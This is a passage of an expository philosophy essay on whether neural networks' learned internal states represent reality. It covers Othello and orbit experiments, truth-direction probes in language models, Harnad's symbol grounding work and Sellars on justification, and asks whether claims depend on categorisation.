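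Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks more stable. They varied how many past positions a network could use, and used linear probes to look for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. The table shows roughly how much of each quantity's variation the probes accounted for.

| Past positions the network could see | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
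|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

A network given only two positions learned something like Newton's description, while one given a hundred learned something like Kepler's and made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the first would cope better with situations unlike those in training. Because they relied on probes, it is uncertain whether either network used the quantities the probes detected to make its predictions. In their simulations the force depends only on the planet's current position, so the input always contained the information needed to calculate it.

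The network with the longer view still matched the world, since the simulated planets do move in ellipses and its states accurately tracked the ellipses' dimensions. The experiments show that a network can predict orbits successfully without representing force. Anyone asking whether a network's states match reality therefore has to specify which part of reality they mean, and Churchland left that choice of domain open.

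### Do different networks arrive at the same space?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks develop similar internal arrangements because they are all approaching the structure of a single underlying reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Landau and Keren explain, Huh's team compared networks by whether the same pairs of inputs were close together in each, much as Laakso and Cottrell had done with small colour networks. The similarity increased as the networks became larger and more capable, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text.

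Later work has weakened the evidence. According to Landau and Keren, Fabian Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that accidental similarities become more common as networks grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. A more modest, local similarity remained, which they think reflects structures that are useful for particular tasks.

The agreement is strong in a narrower domain. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. With enough games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time, though error rates rose to between about 3 and 6 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then tried to rotate each model's internal space to match another's. One of their methods used no information about which points corresponded,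 much like Churchland's procedure of rotating one solid until its corners meet another's. They report that the models had learned surprisingly similar features of the board.

Networks also resemble brains in some respects. Poldrack describes experiments in which the early layers of an image network best predicted activity in the early visual areas of a monkey's brain, and later layers did so for later areas. Researchers then used such a network to design images that would excite particular neurons, and these images made the neurons fire much faster than any natural picture they had tried. This successful prediction about new images is better evidence than similarity alone. But people had modelled the design of these networks on the visual system.

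Landau and Keren add that even perfect agreement would not determine what the networks represent. A hundred mushroom networks trained on the photographs from the first forest might well all come to represent wet ground. Their agreement would not be independent evidence, because they share the same training data.

### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Poldrack makes a similar argument about brains and networks, based on the number of inputs they could receive. If each pixel can be one of 256 shades of grey, two pixels have 65,536 possible combinations. There are far more possible images of 1.5 million pixels than atoms in the universe, so no system could store the right response to each. Anything that behaves intelligently must therefore exploit the structure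 of the world, and Poldrack concludes that it must contain states that reflect this structure.

The argument is good evidence against the idea that successful networks only memorise. It also fits Othello, where the network's success with unfamiliar games would be very hard to explain if nothing inside it corresponded to the board. But it does not show which structure a network has used. Wet ground was a real regularity in the first forest, and so are textures and the patterns people can't see in photographs of gibbons.

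Some of a network's success is also unsurprising, because training adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a similar point about science when he replied to Putnam that successful theories are the ones that survived competition. Training therefore explains why the mushroom network did well on photographs like those it had learned from, but not how a network can do well in very different conditions.

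The argument from success becomes stronger as the tests become more varied. Suppose that training could produce any of 1,000 networks, of which 100 respond to mushrooms' caps and 900 to shortcuts. All 100 cap networks and 300 of the shortcut networks do well in the first forest, so a network that does well there has only a 1 in 4 chance of responding to caps. If only 10 of those 300 also do well in a second forest with different ground, the chance rises to 100 in 110, or about 91 per cent. Even then, the argument supports a match only with whatever the tests made necessary. Predicting orbits, for example, made the ellipse or the force useful, but not both.

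### Directions that separate true from false

Researchers can test more directly whether a network's internal states are related to truth by using language models. They give a model statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", record its activations, and look for a direction in activation space that separates the true statements from the false ones. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

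As an invented example, suppose there are only two units. If the average is (0.8, 0.3) for true statements and (0.2, 0.5) for false ones, the direction is (0.6, −0.2), and the point halfway between the averages is (0.5, 0.4). A new statement that produces (0.7, 0.2) differs from the halfway point by (0.2, −0.2). Multiplying this difference by the direction, unit by unit, and adding the products gives 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. This is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

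Such a direction might reflect something simpler than truth, such as how often "Paris" and "France" occur together. The sentence "Paris is not in France" helps test this, because it is false but contains the same pair of words. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on statements with it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether this failure is general and suggests that it depends more on the language model than on the probe.

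*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that what a probe detects also depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onward. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 were wrong almost every time, classifying true statements as false. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds correctly. A likely explanation is that the earlier layers represent whether a subject and a description go together, and the effect of "not" appears only later. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore conclude either that the probe tracks truth or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

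Garg's test gives similarly mixed results. A program that relied only on wording could judge statements about which of two numbers is larger with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so we can learn little from probes trained and tested on those statements. But Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also trained probes on statements about numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish into English. These probes reached 97 per cent accuracy, while a program that relied on wording scored 49 per cent, no better than guessing. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities scored 96 to 99 per cent on negated translations. This is good evidence that some models have a signal that separates true statements from false ones even when the statements are negated and the topic changes.

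The signal may still represent what well-informed people would accept rather than what is true. Such people would accept most true statements, and the models learned from text they wrote. As with Warsaw and Kraków, truth and acceptance differ only when people are wrong, and simple facts about cities and translations do not test such cases.

### When would such a state be a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state of a language model should meet before we call it belief-like. It should be accurate, at least on topics where we can expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so that a model that gives "Paris is in France" a value of 0.9 does not also give its negation 0.8. It should be uniform, meaning that the same signal should work across topics. Finally, the model should use it to produce its answers.

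The truth directions partly meet some of these standards. Probes have been accurate on simple facts and, in the better cases, uniform across several topics. Success with negation is a small part of coherence, which also covers "and", "or" and longer chains of reasoning. Marks and Tegmark tested use by altering activations along the direction they had found, and could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Coherence and use matter more here than accuracy, because people have many false beliefs, and a model's states could be beliefs even if most of them were wrong.

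A model's answers are an unreliable guide to its learned internal states, because a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. A lucky guess counts as a success even if nothing inside the model made that answer more likely than the others.

Herrmann and Levinstein assume that the internal states they study can be true or false, and ask which of them behave like beliefs. Even if a model's states met all four standards, Davidson would still ask whether the model understood that it could be mistaken. Stalnaker, by contrast, would have been willing to assign truth conditions to much simpler states.

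### What each position predicts

Churchland's account predicts that a network succeeds because the distances between its internal states preserve similarities in the world. The Othello models fit this fairly well, since different models arrange their states similarly and altering a model's representation of one square has the right effect on its moves. Their tendency to treat boards that allow the same moves alike fits less well, because it suggests that the similarities are partly between opportunities for action. A truth direction, which separates true sentences from false ones, doesn't count against the account, because a network can sort sentences this way without its own states being true or false.

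On theories such as Shea's, a state represents whatever it has to correspond to for the system to succeed, so altering the correspondence should alter the success. The Othello interventions are close to the ideal test of this claim. After an intervention, the network outputs moves that are illegal in the actual game, and we can explain these errors by the fact that its state misrepresents one square. The theory also fits the orbit experiments, since it would count a network that depends on ellipses as representing ellipses. It is harder to use the theory to determine whether the Othello network represents the board or the set of boards that allow the same moves, which is a new instance of the familiar indeterminacy problem.

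Success semantics predicts that a system with a single goal will have states with coarse contents, and that adding goals will make those contents finer. Dalla Riva's model of perception implies something similar, and Vafa and colleagues' results for Othello fit both. But the probes recovered almost the whole board, including squares that could make no difference to the next move. Training on one task can evidently leave a network with more information than the task needs.

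Hutto can accept all the correspondences and deny that they are contents. He would say that the intervention made the network respond as it would have responded to a different game. That description predicts the same moves as saying that the network misrepresented the board. For Davidson and Brandom, the experiments on games and orbits hardly bear on truth, because neither network makes claims. The work on negation is more relevant to Brandom, who thinks that the parrot does not grasp what its words rule out. A signal that reverses when "not" enters a sentence is a small part of such a grasp, and the mushroom network could not have it because it has no way to deny anything.

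## Whether true-or-false claims depend on earlier categorisation

Pigeons can sort photographs without making any claims about them, which shows that sorting can exist without claims, but not that claims depend on earlier sorting. To support that dependence, we have to ask whether anyone or anything could make a claim without first being able to treat things as belonging to kinds.

People who say that claims depend on categorisation may mean that the ability to sort things develops before the ability to make claims, in a child's life or in the history of a species. They may mean that claims get their meaning from sorting, so "That is a horse" would mean nothing if nobody had ever been able to tell horses from other things. Or they may mean that an act of sorting produces each claim, as when someone recognises an animal and then says what it is.

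Infants and other animals sort things without being able to talk, so sorting comes earlier. This does little to show that true-or-false claims depend on sorting, since children also crawl before they talk, and nobody thinks the word "horse" gets its meaning from crawling.

### Where the first concepts come from

Churchland thinks that categorisation produces true-or-false claims. He calls the propositional attitudes that perception sometimes leads to "parasitic" on a deeper activity, which usually guides movement without them. On this view, a driver can think that the lorry ahead is braking only because her visual system has already turned the light from the lorry into a pattern in a learned space.

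Churchland also argues that learning cannot consist only of accepting some propositions and rejecting others, because that would not explain where a child's first concepts come from. A child who wonders whether dogs bite must already have the concepts *dog* and *bite*. Churchland thinks gradual changes in the connections between neurons can produce first concepts, just as such changes gave the face network a region for Mary.

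The argument shows that our first concepts must come from something other than accepting propositions, but it does not show that they come from learning to sort. They could be innate, as Jerry Fodor thought most concepts are. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2003), in *Cognition is categorization*, suggests testing Fodor's view by opening a dictionary at random, picking half a dozen nouns, verbs or adjectives, and asking whether we were born knowing what they apply to. For most words, it seems we were not. But we may have learned many of these categories through language, and such categories cannot explain how we first came to understand language.

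### From sorting to statements

Harnad's account begins with trial and error. For him, something categorises when it has learned to respond in one way to one kind of thing and in another way to another kind. A pigeon can learn to peck one key for black circles and another for white ones, because only the right pecks bring food. Wind blows sand in different directions, but the sand doesn't categorise, because it never improves and nothing it does counts as a mistake.

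Some categories take years to learn this way. Experts who sort newborn chicks by sex say they needed years of supervised practice, and they usually cannot explain how they tell the sexes apart. The psychologist Irving Biederman worked out which features of the chicks mattered and explained them to novices using pictures. The novices soon reached a standard that normally takes months of training.

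For Harnad, the great advantage of language is that once people can sort things into categories, they can name those categories and combine the names into statements that teach other people new categories. Cangelosi and Harnad's *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* gives the example of a child who can pick out horses and striped things and knows both names, but has never seen a zebra. Somebody tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. At the zoo, she can then recognise a zebra using the two abilities she already has.

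| Animal | Looks like a horse | Has stripes | Child's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown pony | Yes | No | Not a zebra |
| Tiger | No | Yes | Not a zebra |
| Zebra | Yes | Yes | Zebra |
| Pony with painted stripes | Yes | Yes | Zebra (wrong) |

She recognises the zebra the first time she sees one, without any practice. The description is only approximate, since it also fits the painted pony, but someone can refine it by telling her more.

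If a child knows the names of ten features, a description can require each feature, rule it out or leave it open, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible descriptions. But she also has to understand words like "is", "with" and "not", which do not name anything she could learn to sort. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, points out that "cat" refers to something whereas "if" only has a use, and that only a whole proposition is true or false. Sorting may therefore explain what the words in a claim refer to, but it does not explain how people join them into a claim.

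A description that uses the words "horse" and "stripes" doesn't help a child who doesn't know them, and looking them up would only give her more words. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990, and the vector grounding problem is a later version of it. He concluded that people must learn some words by sorting the things those words name.

### Foragers that learn from calls

Cangelosi and Harnad used a computer simulation to test whether learning from names is an advantage. Simulated foragers moved around a grid of 400 squares containing 40 mushrooms. Each mushroom could have any of five features, but only two mattered. The foragers had to eat mushrooms with spotted tops and mark the position of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom had both features, they had to eat it, mark its position and return there later. A small neural network trained with backpropagation controlled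 each forager.

All the foragers first learned from the mushrooms' features when to eat and when to mark, and made the calls EAT and MARK as they did so. They then had to learn when to return. The "toilers" learned this from the features too, while the "thieves" had only another forager's calls to learn from. The best thieves returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best toilers. Cangelosi and Harnad also ran simulations that started with 50 foragers of each type, and the 20 most successful foragers in each generation had five offspring each. In fewer than 10 generations, all the foragers were thieves.

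The simulation shows that learning from calls can be a considerable advantage, but it does not show foragers learning from statements. Nobody told the thieves that they should return to any mushroom they should both eat and mark. They learned this by trial and error, with backpropagation correcting them as it did the toilers. Their task was easier because the calls left out the three features that did not matter. Nothing in the simulation corresponds to the child at the zoo, who needed no corrections because she understood a sentence.

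### How many words have to come from sorting

Harnad and several colleagues have also studied how many words a person must know before she can learn all the others from definitions. If a dictionary defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large", she must already know one of the two words to learn the other from it. So the words she starts with must include at least one from every such circle of definitions.

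A word is definable from a starting set U if every word in its definition, ignoring grammatical words such as "if" and "the", is either in U or definable from U. U is a grounding set if every other word in the dictionary is definable from it. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) illustrates this with a tiny dictionary. Someone who knows certain core words in it can learn "color" and "eatable", then "fruit", "red" and "yellow", and finally "apple", "banana" and "tomato".

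Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, looked for the smallest grounding sets in four English dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Smallest grounding set found | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 452 | 1.5% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 1,396 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 1,094 | 1.3% |

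For the two larger dictionaries, slightly smaller sets may exist, because finding the smallest takes an enormous amount of computation. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also simplified the problem by using only the most common meaning of each word and ignoring word order.

The results suggest that a few hundred words could be enough in principle, but not that people learn those words by sorting things. Each dictionary has a huge number of equally small grounding sets. In those that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found, more than half of the words came from a central group whose members the dictionary defines in terms of one another. People tend to learn these central words young and use them often, but the words are no more concrete on average than most of the dictionary. If people learned them by seeing and handling things, we might expect more of them to be words for things we can point to.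 But the other words in the grounding sets come from a more concrete group, so the evidence is mixed.

### Signals that both describe and direct

The calls in the mushroom simulation are partly reports and partly orders. EAT, for example, goes with both spotted tops and eating. Ruth Millikan thinks that the simplest signals are all like this. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. A hen's food call, for example, both informs her chicks that there is food and brings them to it. The philosopher William Harms adds that we cannot translate such signals exactly into English, because "There is food here" leaves out the order and "Come and eat" leaves out the report.

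A signal could become more purely descriptive if animals began to use it in different ways. Suppose a call always occurs when there is water by the rocks. A thirsty animal might go there to drink, and a hungry one might go there to catch other animals that come to drink, while an animal that needed neither would ignore the call. The call would then occur reliably with the water but not with any one action. The caller also would not have to know what each listener needed, whereas it would if it were giving orders.

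Simon Huttegger has modelled this difference with signalling games. Following a suggestion by David Lewis, he treats a signal as more like an order if the sender works out what to do, and more like a report if the receiver does. His models show how evolution could produce signals of both kinds.

Some animals interpret signals flexibly. Palazzolo's *What is Animal Communication?* (2026) describes how putty-nosed monkeys make their eagle call for falling trees as well as for eagles. When monkeys hear the call together with the sound of a falling tree, they do not respond as they would to a predator, so their response depends on other information as well as the call.

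This evolutionary story would explain how describing became separate from giving orders, but not how anything came to be true or false. Papineau thinks an eagle call is already true or false, whereas Hutto thinks nothing is until there are public symbols. Palazzolo warns that a theory as general as Millikan's is not the best tool for explaining how language evolved. Millikan's theory covers both the hen's call and the sentence "It is raining", but does not describe the psychological mechanisms that make them different.

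### Colours that a speaker has never seen

People born blind can talk about colours, although they have never sorted anything by how its colour looks. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think definitions cannot teach us words for new sensations, because we have to experience a sensation to know what the word for it refers to. This seems to imply that someone born blind cannot understand the word "yellow".

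Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults understand a great deal about colour. They were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. They also reasoned similarly about the colours of imaginary objects. So a blind person who says that bananas are yellow can draw conclusions from that claim and explain why it might be true, rather than just repeat it.

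Her claim is also true, although it did not come from sorting anything by colour. But "yellow" applies to bananas and not to cucumbers because other speakers can see the difference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that he could talk about elms, even though he could not tell an elm from a beech, because other people could identify them. These cases suggest that claims can depend on a community's ability to sort things, even when an individual speaker cannot sort them.

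However, Putnam could tell trees from houses, and a blind person can recognise a banana by its shape and smell, so neither case shows that someone could make a claim without being able to sort anything.

### Models that learn only from text

A language model that has learned only from text is a more extreme case, because it has never sorted anything except pieces of text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how such models represent colour words with a standard map of how alike colours look to people. The two arrangements partly matched, even though the models had never received an image. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 the colour names for some numerical colour codes, then asked it to name others. GPT-3 did much better than when they paired the codes with names at random, which suggests that it could use relations between colours that it had learned from text.

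Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They distinguish three ways of connecting words with the world: by perceiving and acting, through reliable channels of information, and by taking part in a community whose members give one another reasons. In their view, a model cannot add to the connections people have already made between words and things, but it can lose some of them when it makes things up.

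Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, agrees that the models lack grounding but says they cheat rather than circumvent the problem. A child who learns about zebras from a description relies on words she has already connected with things. According to Harnad, a text-only model has no such words, so it cannot learn from descriptions as the child does, however many it processes. Adding a camera would not be enough, because the system would have to learn by acting on things and having its mistakes corrected. Harnad's standard is a robot that can do everything a person can do with things.

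Harnad nevertheless accepts that a language model could teach a child what a zebra is. The words of a definition must be grounded for the person learning from it, but not for the source, which could just as well be a dictionary. This implies that a system without grounding can produce a true and informative sentence, though Harnad denies that the system understands it.

*Understanding AI* (2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large collections of text mirror the world to some extent. But "understanding" can mean several things. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets the word aside and separates whether a model's words are connected with things from whether the model has intentions to communicate, since it could have one without the other.

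Even if text-only models understand what they produce, they do not show that claims can get their meaning without any categorisation. The people who wrote the training texts could tell yellow from green, and the models' arrangement of colour words came from what those people wrote. A counterexample would require a language about the world whose speakers had never been able to tell any things in the world apart.

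### Mathematical claims

There may be nothing to perceive in mathematics, but Harnad thinks we still learn about numbers first-hand, by telling small quantities apart, counting, and repeatedly adding one. Other people can then explain what a prime number is, although we may have to try dividing a few numbers before we understand. On this account, even the claim "There is no largest prime" gets its meaning from things we have learned to do, through a long series of definitions.

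Computer-checked proofs make it harder to argue that every mathematical claim comes from categorisation. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

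Claude's learned internal states presumably helped it find the proof, much as Churchland would expect, but they were not essential to the result. A program that listed every possible Lean proof, shortest first, would eventually reach a proof of the same statement without having learned any categories, though it would take impossibly long. The checker applies fixed rules to symbols and hasn't learned to recognise true statements about primes either. We could call this sorting, since the checker has to treat two copies of a symbol as the same, but it would be sorting symbols, not the numbers the proof is about.

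The proof checker cannot establish whether the formal statement it has verified expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People have to judge that, and they may rely on an understanding of number that began with counting. A philosopher who thinks that axioms and rules alone give mathematical statements their meaning would disagree. The proof does not settle that dispute, so it is safer to say only that claims about the physical world get their meaning from sorting.

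### How words change categories

Words can also influence the sorting they seem to depend on. Kim Plunkett, Jon-Fan Hu and Leslie Cohen (2008) showed ten-month-old infants drawings of invented animals that fell naturally into two groups. They then showed the infants new drawings in silence and used how long the infants looked at each one to infer which categories they had formed.

| What the infants heard with the drawings | Categories they formed |
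|---|---|
| No names | Two |
| A different name for each group | Two |
| The same name for every animal | One |
| Two names, assigned at random | None |

The infants could not yet say any words, but the names changed how they grouped the animals. So even if infants can sort things before they talk, other people's language may already have partly shaped the categories that their first words name.

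Speech also helps younger infants form categories. Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Sandra Waxman found in 2010 that infants aged three and four months formed a category of dinosaurs or fish if they heard a phrase that named each picture, but not if they heard a tone. These infants probably did not take the phrases to be names, because in a later study lemur calls had the same effect at that age, though they no longer did by six months.

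Cangelosi and Harnad report a related effect in their foragers. The internal states for mushrooms to return to and those for mushrooms only to eat were on average 1.10 apart in the toilers' networks and 1.25 apart in the thieves', so learning from calls seemed to separate the categories further. But the thieves' figure appears to come from tests in which they received calls and no information about the mushrooms' features. The larger distance may therefore reflect how easy the calls were to tell apart, rather than a change in how the thieves saw the mushrooms.

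These findings are evidence against the view that categorisation is finished before language begins. They do not show that all categorisation depends on language, since the infants who heard no names still formed two categories.

### Why sorting does not justify a claim

Wilfrid Sellars raised a different difficulty in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Many philosophers had thought our knowledge rests on experiences that justify our claims without depending on any other knowledge. Sellars asked whether such an experience has a proposition as its content. If it does, having it requires concepts, which he thought people acquire only by learning a great deal else. If it does not, it can cause someone to make a claim but cannot be a reason for the claim, because nothing follows from it.

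John in the tie shop can sort ties by colour in daylight. Sellars holds that John's statement "This tie is green" expresses knowledge only if John also knows that such statements are usually true when he makes them in daylight. This seems to start a regress, because John would need earlier observations to learn that he is reliable, and those would need the same support. Sellars replies that John can learn that he is reliable later. John may then remember that his earlier responses were right, even though they did not count as knowledge at the time.

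A reliabilist such as Churchland will reject this condition. Imagine a person who sorts chicks correctly 95 per cent of the time but has never found out how well he does. A reliabilist would say that he can know a chick is female, while Sellars would say that he is only a good instrument for finding out. But even a reliabilist should agree that this person could not defend his claim if challenged. To do that, he would need to know something about his record, and looking at more chicks would not help unless he also learned which of his answers had been right.

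This argument is about what justifies claims, so it is compatible with the idea that claims get some of their meaning from sorting. It shows that a person who can only sort cannot yet do everything people do with claims.

### Which kind of dependence survives

The most defensible view is that claims about the physical world get part of their meaning from someone's ability to sort some of the things they are about. That ability may belong to other speakers, as when a blind person talks about yellow, and it may rely on instruments or reasoning as well as the senses. The idea that sorting produces each claim is too strong, except in the trivial sense that people have to recognise the words they use.

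Even the more defensible version does not show that the original sorting was pre-propositional. A botanist who identifies an elm may reason from beliefs about the shape of its leaves, so her sorting involves propositions. The sorting that helps infants learn their first words is a better candidate, because they cannot yet reason in a public language. But if Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right that infants already think in a code structured like a language, that sorting may involve propositions too, and we cannot tell from the infants' success at sorting whether it does.

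The mushroom network shows that a claim can get its meaning from sorting done outside the system that produces it. When the program prints "poisonous", the word has its usual meaning because people learned, sometimes by falling ill, which mushrooms were dangerous, and taught one another what to call them. The word would mean the same even if the network had sorted the photographs at random.
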